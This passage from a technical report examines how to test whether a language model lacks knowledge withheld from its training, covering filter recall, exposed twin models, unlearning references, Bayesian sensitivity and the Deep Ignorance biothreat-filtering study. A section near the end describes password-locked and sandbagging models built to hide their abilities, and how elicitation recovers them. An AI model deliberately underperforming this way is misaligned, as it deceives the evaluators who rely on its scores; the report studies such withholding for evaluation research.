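- The 3.52 million are 98% of all the targets, so the training set originally held about 3.59 million.
- About 72,000 target documents remain. At 1,000 tokens each, they contain 72 million tokens.

These figures are estimates. If the developer measured recall on 500 target documents and the filter missed ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.7%, which would leave about 35,000 to 130,000 target documents in the training set. Precision is even harder to extrapolate from a test sample to the full training set, because it depends on how common the target documents are. A filter tested on a sample rich in biology will have higher precision there than on ordinary web pages.

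Recall does not limit what the model can learn either. If the filter independently has a 2% chance of missing each document, it has an 82% chance of removing every copy of a fact that appears in ten documents, and a 13% chance for a fact in 100 documents. For a fact in 1,000 documents, the chance is about two in a billion, and on average 20 copies remain. Real misses cluster because documents about the same fact tend to share vocabulary, so the filter may miss every copy of a rare fact described in unusual terms.

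How much a model learns from the leftovers has to be tested. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the withheld subject. When a filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the models became noticeably better at Spanish. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model learned to answer 25% of the questions about invented people and things from 26 million tokens, about 0.01% of its training data. They adjusted how often those texts appeared to make sure the model learned from them, so scattered leftovers would probably teach less per token, but 72 million tokens is still not negligible.

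An experimenter can measure the effect directly by training several exposed models on known amounts of the withheld data. Shilov and colleagues did this by adding increasing amounts of Spanish to the full English set and recording each model's loss on Spanish. With a curve of score against amount, a developer who estimates that 72 million tokens got through can look up the score that amount would produce.

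When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted their classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to catch more of the withheld subject, but this also removes more of everything else, and in Rathi and Radford's tests it raised the loss on all the text they tested.

The test set needs its own selection method. Glarou and Jaggi point out that the classifier that filtered their training data also picked some of their test documents. If the classifier misses a certain kind of medical article, those articles stay in the training set and out of the medical test, and the filter looks better than it is. They therefore also tested the models on PubMed articles and medical exams, which the classifier had not selected.

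An experimenter can make the comparison exact by defining *W* as the documents the filter removed and restoring exactly those documents to the exposed twin's training data. Δ then measures the effect of removing them. It may understate the effect of withholding the whole subject, because both models trained on the relevant documents that the filter missed and can answer from them. Some of Δ may also come from lost knowledge of neighbouring subjects, because *W* includes documents the filter removed by mistake.

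### How withheld data return in later training

Many developers end pretraining with an *annealing* phase on a smaller, higher-quality mix, often rich in science and worked examples. A filter that covers only the main training set can miss the most instructive documents, so *Deep Ignorance* filtered its annealing mix too. Data seen late in training also have more influence on the finished model. Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint statistical markers to some of the training text and detected those added late in training more reliably than those added early. But early exposure has a lasting effect too. Rathi and Radford found that a filter switched on 40% of the way through training was only about a tenth as effective as one that ran from the start.

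Instruction data can also reintroduce the withheld subject. The twins should go through identical fine-tuning, but if the examples contain facts from the withheld data, the restricted model learns what its pretraining filter was supposed to keep out, and Δ shrinks. The remedy is to run the filter over the instruction data and fine-tune both models on the filtered version.

Material from another model that knows the subject is harder to control. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model trained on text from before 1931. They used current Claude models to judge its answers and to converse with it. An earlier version spoke in listicles after the judged stage, even though the judge only rated its answers. They also found that modern AI systems for reading scanned pages tend to insert modern facts into old texts.

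Training material with no visible connection to the withheld subject might also transfer information about it. In *subliminal learning*, a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates unrelated text, such as number sequences. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquires the same trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. It also describes a variant in which the teacher generates no text, and researchers select existing preference data by how well they agree with the teacher. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The traits in these experiments are also preferences, which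 are very different from technical knowledge such as a protocol for growing a virus. Still, a developer can avoid the problem by generating training text with the restricted model itself, or with another model that was never trained on the withheld data.

### The order of training and the choice of reference

The result of unlearning depends on the order of a model's training data, so an evaluator who wants a reference model that was never trained on the withheld data has to decide which training history it should follow.

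Yu and colleagues first analysed the problem in linear regression with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. One model trains on dataset *A* and then on *B*, and the other on *B* and then on *A*. In each stage, a penalty keeps the weights near their previous values, so the two orders lead to different weights. Both models then unlearn the same forget set of *k* examples by *gradient ascent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to increase the error on those examples. When one model's update is subtracted from the other's, the correct answers cancel out, and the difference between the weights after *t* steps is

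$$\Delta\theta_t = \left(I + \frac{2\eta}{k} X_U^\top X_U\right)^{t} \Delta\theta_0$$

where Δθ<sub>0</sub> is the difference before unlearning, η is the step size and *X<sub>U</sub>* holds the inputs of the forget set. Each step stretches the difference in the directions that the forget set covers and leaves it unchanged in all others. The theorem turns this into a statement about predictions. From some step onwards, the distance *d* between the two models' predictions satisfies

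$$d \ge \frac{\sigma^2 \lVert P\,\Delta\theta_0 \rVert^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

*P* picks out the part of the original difference that lies in the directions covered by the forget set. Here *m* is the number of test inputs, σ measures how strongly those inputs respond to the same directions, and ρ is a positive growth rate. If ρ is 0.1, fifty steps multiply the bound by nearly 14,000. Once *d* exceeds 4ε, the two models cannot both be within ε of the same retrained model.

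Language models behave in a similar way. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, school mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. They then made every model unlearn the refusals in the same way. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the refusals had come first but by only 2.9 when they had come last. Across nearly all the models and methods, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. The order also affected other abilities: for the larger models, the change in mathematics accuracy differed by over 20 percentage points between orders.

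The order even affected whether unlearning extended beyond the exact wording. In a smaller experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on two phrasings of an unsafe answer to each of 40 prompts, along with a refusal, in six orders. They then made it unlearn one phrasing. The other phrasing also became much less likely in two of the orders, but in the remaining four only the targeted phrasing did. An evaluator who tested only that phrasing would have judged all six models successful.

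Neither the theorem nor the experiments cover methods that also train on retained data, and the experiments did not measure how far any model was from a retrained one. Retraining also proceeds in stages, so each order of the retained data generally produces a different reference. The natural choice is to repeat the original model's stages in their original order, without the withheld data. If the withheld data made up a whole stage, the developer has to decide whether to skip that stage or replace it with neutral text. An outside evaluator who doesn't know the original order can train references in several plausible orders and report the range of their scores. An unlearned model whose score falls inside that range behaves like some model that never saw the data, though perhaps not like the one the developer would have trained.

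The same care applies to an exposed twin. If the experimenter adds the withheld data at the end of training, recency will make the twin better at the subject than if the data had been spread throughout, and Δ will be larger.

### What a developer should disclose

Readers can check a claim that two models are "otherwise identical" only if the developer publishes:

1. The definition of the withheld subject, with borderline cases, and the unit of removal. If the unit is the token, the developer should say whether training masked the tokens or replaced them.
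2. The number of documents and tokens removed at each stage, and whether new text, repeated text or a shorter run made up the difference.
3. The filter's recall and precision, the size and source of the samples used to measure them, and an estimate of how many target documents remain.
4. The architecture, tokenizer, batch size, number of steps and learning-rate schedule of both models, and whether the developer tuned any settings for one model alone.
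5. The order of the data, including where in its training the exposed twin met the withheld data.
6. Every dataset used after pretraining, whether the filter covered it, and which other models wrote, transcribed, selected or judged any of the material.
7. For an unlearned model, the order of its training stages and the order used for the reference.
8. How the developer chose the test questions, and whether the filter's classifier played any part in choosing them.
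9. Both models' scores on unrelated and neighbouring subjects, and the number of training runs behind each score.

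## What each pattern of results supports

The restricted model and its exposed twin can produce four combinations of results on the same test. In the table below, a model "answers" if its score exceeds random guessing by more than scores usually differ between repeated training runs. The interpretations are inferences from how the two training sets differ, not an established classification.

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
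|---|---|---|
| Only the twin answers | The test can detect the knowledge, and the withheld data made the difference | Whether the restricted model has weaker or less direct knowledge that this test misses |
| Neither answers | Very little about the restricted model | Whether the test is too hard, the twin failed to learn, or both models withhold answers |
| Both answer | A model can pass this test without the withheld data | Whether it learned the answers elsewhere, infers them, or benefits from flaws in the test |
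| Only the restricted model answers | Exposure lowered the score, or the comparison is faulty | Whether the cause is the data, the fine-tuning, an error or chance |

If only the twin answers correctly, the developer can claim that the withheld data made a difference. Showing that the restricted model lacks the knowledge takes more evidence, because a test that detects the twin's extensive knowledge may still miss a small amount in the restricted model. A model whose training data rarely included the word "catheter" may also fail a question about catheters that it could answer if it were asked in plainer words, so evaluators should try both wordings.

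If neither model answers, the exposed twin may not have retained the withheld data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair trained on web text, and the other trained on the same text with extra book passages, biographies and benchmark questions inserted. Two models trained with extra material would have been useless as exposed twins. One received the material only in the first quarter of training and did not remember it by the end. The other trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and still failed the original questions.

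When both models answer, one possible reason is that the developer removed the wrong documents. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) altered documents that seemed relevant to particular questions, such as those mentioning both France and Paris, then repeated that part of a model's training. They found that current methods of identifying relevant documents do not fully explain what a model can do.

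Only the restricted model might answer, because exposure to material in training can lower a model's score on it. Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a test that asks which of two words fits a blank in a sentence, into a model's training data. They inserted some items as multiple-choice questions, then tested the model on the same items as completed sentences. The model did worse on these than on items it had never seen, and its accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose. Fine-tuning might have a similar effect if the twin recognises a dangerous subject and refuses, while the restricted model doesn't recognise it and tries to answer.

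Average scores can hide a mixture of these outcomes. Suppose the twin answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the restricted model answers 40. The twin may have answered all 40 of those correctly too, which would suggest that both models share a body of knowledge. Or it may have missed 15 of them. If the twin should know everything the restricted model knows, those 15 suggest guessing or differences between training runs. Evaluators should therefore report the number of questions in each row of the table as well as the two totals.

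### An unlearned model between two references

Interpreting an unlearned model's score requires comparing it with the scores of the exposed model (usually the original, before unlearning) and the never-trained reference. A score between those two suggests partial removal. A score that matches the reference's shows only that the model has passed this particular test, and a score below the reference's needs a separate explanation.

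In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to remove half of the training pictures of one class.

| Model | Removed pictures classified correctly | New pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 94.8% |
| Original, trained further on the retained pictures | 100.0% | 94.3% |
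| Retrained without the removed pictures | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 38.6% | 86.0% |

The retrained model classifies nine in ten of the removed pictures correctly because it learned from the other half of the class. An evaluator who expected a score near zero would wrongly conclude that the model had been trained on the removed pictures. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the removed pictures with ordinary training on the rest, produces a model that scores close to the retrained one. But when the researchers trained both models on the removed pictures again, the NegGrad+ model returned almost to the original model's loss after one pass, while the retrained model needed about 17. The similar scores therefore did not show that NegGrad+ had removed everything the model learned from those pictures.

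Gradient ascent alone scores far below the reference. Hsu and colleagues consider this more tolerable than a score above the reference, because the model has lost the ability to recognise the pictures. But for a language model, a low score doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. On open questions, a model can score zero by refusing or by producing gibberish. On four-option questions with the options in random order, gibberish or a fixed choice of letter should match the right answer about a quarter of the time. A score well below 25% suggests that the model has some information about which option is right and avoids that option. That information may come from the original training or from the unlearning, since many unlearning methods train on the answers they are supposed to remove. This is an inference from how the scoring works, and none of these studies reports it as a finding.

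Even an exact match with the reference applies only to the questions in the test. Hsu and colleagues also compared their models on slightly altered copies of the removed pictures, using the ratio

$$r = \frac{P(\text{unlearned model classifies the altered picture correctly})}{P(\text{retrained model classifies it correctly})}$$

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model still has an advantage on slightly changed versions of a picture it was supposed to forget. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the removed pictures showed this leftover knowledge when the changes were barely visible. Rewording a text is roughly equivalent to changing a picture slightly, so evaluators should repeat the three-way comparison for each wording and each method of elicitation.

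A model's wrong answers also matter. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes a classifier that was trained without cars and tends to label them as trucks, the most similar class in its training data. An unlearned model that spreads its errors evenly over aeroplanes, frogs and trucks could also have zero accuracy on cars and still be easy to distinguish from this reference classifier.

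Evaluators can also look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of unlearned language models. These classifiers could still tell which texts belonged to the forget set, even when the models' outputs suggested that the removal had worked. The researchers then measured how much of this information the original and unlearned models share, and treated the shared part as leftover knowledge. But some of it may be information that any competent model would extract from reading a text, such as its subject, and only a reference model never trained on those texts can show how much.

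### How much a wrong answer should change the estimate

The outcomes above are all-or-nothing, but an evaluator usually wants a probability. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model knows a certain fact. Let *s* be the test's sensitivity, the probability of a right answer if the model knows the fact, and let *g* be the floor, the probability of a right answer if it doesn't. A wrong answer can arise in two ways. The model may know the fact and fail to show it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or it may not know the fact and fail to guess it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*). By Bayes' rule,

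$$P(\text{known} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-g)}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and the question has four options, so *g* is 0.25. A prior of 0.2 is about the chance that a filter with 98% recall misses at least one of ten documents about a fact.

| Sensitivity | Probability that the fact is known after a wrong answer | After a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 23% |
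| 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 9% |

A wrong answer lowers the probability that the model has the knowledge from 20% to 0.02/0.62, or about 3%, if sensitivity is 0.9, but only to 0.14/0.74, or about 19%, if sensitivity is 0.3. When sensitivity equals the floor, a wrong answer doesn't change the probability. The last row describes a model that tends to withhold what it knows, so a wrong answer makes knowledge slightly more likely. A score below the never-trained reference is suspicious for the same reason.

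Asking more questions of the same kind about a fact adds little evidence, because a model that can't recall the fact for one direct question will probably fail similar questions for the same reason. If ten questions each had a sensitivity of 0.3 and their errors were independent, ten wrong answers would lower the probability from 20% to 11%. The errors are unlikely to be independent, so the actual drop would probably be smaller. A different kind of elicitation is usually more informative than another similar question.

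### Why the twin's score is not the sensitivity

It is tempting to use the exposed twin's score as *s*. But the twin may have read about a fact without learning it. If *e* is the share of the tested facts that the twin learned, its expected score *t* is

$$t = e\,s + (1-e)\,g$$

The twin's score alone doesn't determine the sensitivity, because the score also depends on how many of the facts the twin learned. If the twin scores 60% on four-option questions and learned every fact, the sensitivity is 0.6. If it learned only half of them, the sensitivity is 0.95, because guesses on the other half contribute 12.5 of the 60 points. With the same prior as before, a wrong answer from the restricted model leaves a 12% chance that it has learned the fact in the first case and under 2% in the second.

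Results from Calderon and colleagues show how large the difference can be. Gemini 3 Pro could complete 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages when given the original context. Without step-by-step reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of those when asked in other ways, or about 60% of all the facts. A weaker model that had stored 60% of the facts and could recall all of those would get the same total. The sensitivity of the questions would be 0.63 for Gemini and 1 for the weaker model.

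If a model that knows a fact answers at least as well as one that is guessing, the twin's score *t* can't be higher than the sensitivity *s*. An evaluator who uses *t* as the sensitivity will therefore tend to overestimate the chance that the restricted model knows something, which is safer than underestimating it. But this holds only if any knowledge left in the restricted model is as easy to elicit as the twin's.

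### Planting facts at known frequency

Invented facts give the evaluator more control. The developer makes up harmless facts, inserts each one into the training data a chosen number of times, and tests the finished model on them.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, did this with 2,048 facts, such as that "Arqous" is a spice extracted from celery stalks. For each fact and language, they generated 200 to 300 short texts, including advertisements, news items and forum replies, and wrote five multiple-choice questions with four options each. In their main experiments, they divided the facts into 16 groups of 128 and inserted each group 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They also trained models on single languages to measure how accuracy depends on exposure. In English, accuracy rose from 34% for facts the model had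 never seen to 96% for the most frequent ones. It rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off around 1,000.

The two ends of this curve provide the numbers that the formula needs. The floor is the model's accuracy on facts with no exposures, which was 34%, higher than the 25% expected from blind guessing. In a second set of facts, about people with common names, the floor was 60%. Gaber and colleagues suspect this was because real people had the same names or because the generated questions were flawed. The model scored 96% on the most frequent facts. If it has learned nearly all of them, that score is close to the questions' sensitivity for heavily taught facts.

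In the middle of the curve, a low score again reflects a mix of facts the model didn't learn and facts it learned but didn't show. But the evaluator may not need to separate the two to support a claim about withheld data. Often the useful quantity is the probability that the test detects a fact that appeared 20 times in training, which the curve gives directly. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) similarly treats learning a fact as a curve of recall against exposures rather than an all-or-nothing event.

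Researchers should choose at random which facts to insert and how often, as in *Hubble*, where texts appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Otherwise the more frequent facts might also be the easier ones. The training run also has to be the right size. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies produced weaker memorization when the training set had 500 billion tokens than when it had 100 billion, and that an 8-billion-parameter model memorized rarer texts than a 1-billion-parameter model did. A curve from a small trial run could therefore overstate or understate how much a larger run would memorize.

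A developer can plant the same facts in both the restricted model and its twin. If both models recall these facts equally well but only the twin answers questions about the withheld subject, a general loss of ability or a general tendency to refuse can't easily explain the restricted model's failure. This test is a proposal based on the design of the pair, and it would not detect a refusal limited to the withheld subject.

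### Whether the measured sensitivity carries over

The main weakness of this inference is that planted facts and exposed twins measure sensitivity to knowledge stated directly and often in the training data. Anything a restricted model still knows about the withheld subject probably came from a few documents that the filter missed or from combining facts in the retain set. A test that detects 96% of frequently stated facts may detect a much smaller share of this knowledge.

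There is good evidence that sensitivity depends on how the model learned a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, against 63.3% from the least-viewed. With a prior of 0.2 and a negligible floor, if the model fails to recall a fact, the chance that it has stored it is 4% for a popular fact and 8% for a rare one. The form of the text also matters. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models' answers improved least when they learned invented facts from structured lists, and models remembered the facts better when they learned from more varied documents.

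The prompt can matter even more. In *Hubble*, an 8-billion-parameter model whose training data contained a biography only 16 times could fill in a missing detail with almost perfect accuracy when the prompt included the rest of the biography, but it was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name. Wei and colleagues therefore describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorized.

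They also tested knowledge that the training text only implied. They planted conversations, each written to reflect a certain personality, under invented usernames. The model did little better than chance at choosing which of ten personality descriptions matched a username. When it had to choose the username that matched a description, it reached at most 34% accuracy, and only for conversations it had seen 64 times. If the sensitivity is 0.34 and the floor is 0.1, a wrong answer lowers a prior of 20% only to about 15%.

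A test in one language can almost completely miss knowledge a model learned in another. Gaber and colleagues estimated that, for a model trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in one language improved answers in the other 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. At that rate, a thousand Arabic documents would improve English answers about as much as nine English ones. The figure was 5.9% for a larger model, and Skow and colleagues found much stronger transfer when they fine-tuned finished models, so the 0.9% rate does not apply generally. Still, a test's sensitivity to facts planted in English is weak evidence of its sensitivity to leaks in Arabic.

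An evaluator cannot safely borrow a sensitivity figure from another model. Gekhman and colleagues compared how well three models' internal activity and output probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones. They found 57% more knowledge with the internal measure than with the output measure in a Gemma model, but only 14% more in a Llama model.

A model that withholds answers is harder still, because measurements on a cooperative model don't show how often a withholding one will answer. One response is to build a withholding model on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They could see each model's full ability by using the password, then measure how much of the hidden ability a method recovered without it. On tasks with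 long written answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the ability, whereas MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weak model recovered less, however many were used.

Results were less consistent for other models built to withhold. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, prompting was unreliable, and a single correct demonstration restored the performance of every underperforming model but sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a method may succeed on a planted model only because that model is easy to elicit from, so success may not show that the method is strong.

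### Graded doses and several methods

The best way to address light exposure is to measure sensitivity at low doses. If a filter leaves about 20 copies of a fact, facts planted 20 times give a much better estimate of sensitivity than facts planted 1,000 times.

Suppose a model answers 50% of questions about such facts, against a floor of 34%. A single wrong answer lowers a prior of 20% only to 16%. But over 128 facts, the gap of 16 percentage points is more than 2.5 times its standard error, if each fact has one question and the errors are independent. The test can therefore detect light exposure across many facts, even though it provides almost no evidence about any one fact. An evaluator could report this as a detection limit: "this test would probably have revealed knowledge of the subject equivalent to 20 exposures per fact."

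Repeating the measurement with several elicitation methods addresses part of the remaining problem, but each method needs its own floor and sensitivity. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare stored facts from 63% to 83%. It also let models built for such reasoning correctly answer questions about 5–20% of the facts that had seemed absent. If reasoning also raises the floor from zero to 10%, a wrong answer becomes more informative, leaving about a 4% chance that the fact is stored instead of 8%. A right answer becomes less informative, leaving a 68% chance that the fact is stored, whereas without reasoning it was almost conclusive.

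Developers can extend the same approach to inference by planting two premises in separate documents and asking the model for the conclusion. They could vary the number of inference steps as well as the number of copies. This would show whether a method can detect knowledge that the model has to infer, though an invented two-step puzzle may be a poor proxy for working out a laboratory procedure from general biology.

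The floor for planted questions may differ from the floor for questions about the real subject, which may be easier or harder to guess. Stating a detection limit in exposures assumes that leaked documents teach a model about as much as planted ones, but a detailed manual probably teaches more than a 20-word advertisement for celery spice. Different elicitation methods may all miss the same knowledge, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Planted withholding models can establish sensitivity only for the kinds of withholding that researchers planted.

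When sensitivity is this uncertain, a low final probability has to come mostly from the prior. If the training records justify a *p* of 0.02, a wrong answer on a test with a sensitivity of 0.3 lowers it only to 1.9%, so almost all of the evidence for the low probability comes from the filter.

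## A comparison worked through: models trained with and without biothreat-related text

*Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tests whether filtering text related to biological weapons out of a training set produces models that lack that knowledge, and whether they still lack it after further training. The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared the filtered models with a matching model trained on the unfiltered set, at a scale that few public studies have reached.

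### How the researchers built the models

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in the annealing phase, were split evenly between web pages and more specialised text, mainly scientific papers, Wikipedia and instruction data. The architecture and training settings were the same for every model. The researchers put more science than usual into the annealing mix so that the unfiltered model would do well on their biology test, which made it a better comparison for the filtered models.

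The filter began with a blocklist of specialist terms that Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive subjects. After pruning, the list held 6,178 terms. The *strong filter* dropped every document that contained two or more of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. The *weak filter* worked the same way in the main phase, but in the annealing phase a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and removed only 4.96% of the total. The researchers replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had approved. The blocklist includes narrow terms such as "filoviruses", but also "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", so the strong filter also removed a good deal of ordinary biology.

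The researchers trained the filtered models on some of the retained text twice to match the twin's token count. If the removed documents were of average length, the repeated text came to about 42 billion tokens in the main phase, or 9% of the retained text. The true figure is probably higher, because longer documents are more likely to contain two blocked terms. The researchers did not train a model with the same amount of unrelated text removed, so the models' scores on other subjects are the only check on the effect of this repetition.

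The blocklist caught 98.2% of the target documents in a labelled test set, but this doesn't show how many web pages it missed. The only web pages in the test set were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so it was certain to catch them. The other target documents were scientific papers and versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. A forum post that discusses the same subject in everyday language might contain none of the blocklist's 6,178 terms.

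### Why the researchers cut the test down

The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions that experts wrote about harmless knowledge close to what a biological weapon would require. The test is seriously flawed because someone who knows no biology can score 46% by always picking the longest answer, while blind guessing would score 25%. Three larger models scored between 50% and 55% when the researchers gave them the answer options without the questions.

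They made two smaller tests from it. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868 "robust" multiple-choice questions. The second uses a format the researchers call *cloze*, in which the model reads the question without seeing the options together. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. For this test, they dropped 197 questions that make sense only with the options side by side, such as those with "Both A and D" as an option, and kept 1,076.

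Some shortcuts remained after the first round of filtering. Based on the published figures, the three larger models would still score between 27% and 34% on the 868 robust questions without reading them. The lowest score to expect from a model that knows no relevant biology may therefore be a few points above 25%.

The cut may also have removed some good questions. On the 405 discarded questions, the unfiltered model scored 73.3% and the strongly filtered model 49.1%, a much larger gap than on the robust questions. Filtering out biology text should have made little difference if the discarded questions tested only test-taking skill. One of them asks what an enzyme does when influenza replicates, and only one option correctly describes how the virus copies its genome, so a model that knows this can pick the right answer without seeing the question.

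### The scores, corrected for guessing

If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, its score *s* gives the share *k* of the answers that it knows:

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

This is the earlier formula for the twin's score with sensitivity set to 1 and the floor set to 0.25. *k* is therefore the share of answers the model displays, which may be smaller than the share it has stored.

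EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the web page for the released twin, also gives scores for an "extra-weak" filter. This filter used the classifier in both phases and removed only documents the classifier rated more likely than not to be targets. It removed 0.94% of documents in the main phase and 2.02% in the annealing phase.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Corrected for guessing | Cloze | Corrected for guessing |
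|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered (exposed twin) | 42.97% | 24% | 36.34% | 15% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.02% | 17% | 29.37% | 6% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 12% | 26.77% | 2% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 14% | 24.44% | −1% |

In the cloze format, the strong filter removed all the knowledge the twin could display. In multiple choice, it removed only about two-fifths, from 24% of the questions to 14%. The extra-weak filter had about 60% of the strong filter's effect in both formats, while removing about a ninth as many documents in the main phase. Most of the lost knowledge must therefore have depended on a small set of documents that the classifier could identify with some confidence.

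The twin displays knowledge on only about 208 of the 868 multiple-choice questions and 163 of the 1,076 cloze questions. On all the others, neither model answers better than a guesser. Such shared failures are very little evidence about what the filtered model lacks. Some of the 14% of questions on which the filtered model displays knowledge may also fall outside the twin's 24%.

A stronger twin would have made the comparison more informative. The researchers stopped at 550 billion tokens because the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the original test by then, and they used the rest of their budget for filtered models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the robust questions and 46.3% in the cloze format (53% and 28% after correction). A model of roughly the twin's size can therefore answer many of the questions the twin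 missed. Whether filtering would also remove this additional knowledge is unknown.

### Why the two formats disagree

The multiple-choice result suggests that the filtered model has more than half of the twin's knowledge, and the cloze result suggests it has none. One explanation is that cloze is a harder test. The model can't compare options or eliminate implausible ones, and it may assign a low probability to the exact wording of an answer even if it has learned the fact. The twin's corrected score also falls, from 24% on multiple choice to 15% on cloze.

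But difficulty alone doesn't account for the filtered model's result. The twin kept about 63% of its corrected score when the format changed. If the filtered model's corrected score of 14% reflected the same kind of knowledge, it should have fallen to about 9%, which is a raw cloze score of 31.5%. The model scored 24.44%, and sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Much of its multiple-choice advantage over a guesser probably comes from the options, through leftover shortcuts or elimination based on general biology. If the floor on the robust questions is 30%, the corrected scores are 19% for the twin and 8% for the filtered model. If the floor is 33.5%, the score that the best of the three larger models would get without the questions, the corrected scores are 14% and 3%.

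This calculation is rough because the two tests contain different questions, and the cloze test kept most of the 405 that the robust test dropped. But two other results suggest that the multiple-choice scores include some exam skill. The annealing phase, which contained a lot of instruction data in exam-like formats, raised the unfiltered model's multiple-choice score by 4.7 points and its cloze score by only 0.3. The researchers also tried to elicit correct answers from the filtered models by adjusting their internal activity, using 32 separate questions to find the adjustment. This worked surprisingly well for multiple choice but not for cloze, and they suspect that the adjustment taught the models general tricks for choosing among options.

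A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed exam-style material, leaving it less practised at multiple choice. To test this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from the training portion of MMLU, after running the blocklist over them. If lack of practice had been holding the filtered model back, it should have gained more than the unfiltered one. It gained 1.96 points and the unfiltered model gained 2.07, so the gap stayed at just under ten points. Unfamiliarity with the format is therefore not a plausible explanation for the filtered model's lower score.

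### How much of the difference could be chance

With *n* questions and a score of *s*, the standard error from the choice of questions is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust multiple choice (868) | 42.97% ± 1.7 | 35.37% ± 1.6 | 7.6 ± 2.3 points | 3.3 |
| Cloze (1,076) | 36.34% ± 1.5 | 24.44% ± 1.3 | 11.9 ± 2.0 points | 6.1 |

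Both differences are too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions. The calculation treats the two models' errors as independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller. The filtered model's cloze score does not rule out a small amount of knowledge, because its 95% confidence interval reaches 27%. A true score of 27% would mean that the model knows the answers to nearly 3% of the questions, or about 30 of them.

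These standard errors leave out the variation between training runs, and results on one of the general tests suggest that this variation could matter. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47.1%, the strongly filtered model 47.3% and the weakly filtered model 54.1%. Filtering out virology should not raise this score by seven points, which is about the size of the drop on the robust biology questions.

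LAMBADA is unusually unstable, however. The unfiltered model scored 63.0% on it before the annealing phase, and the extra multiple-choice training raised its later score by almost ten points. Scores on the other three general tests, of academic subjects and common sense, moved by less than two points between the filter settings. The biology scores are also consistent across runs. Four models trained with different combinations of the strong and weak filters scored between 34.0% and 36.8% in multiple choice and between 24.4% and 26.8% in the cloze format. All four are well below the unfiltered model, so the overall effect of filtering is probably real. But the two-point differences among the four could easily be chance, and the researchers report only one unfiltered run, so nobody knows how much the unfiltered model's score would vary.

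### Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

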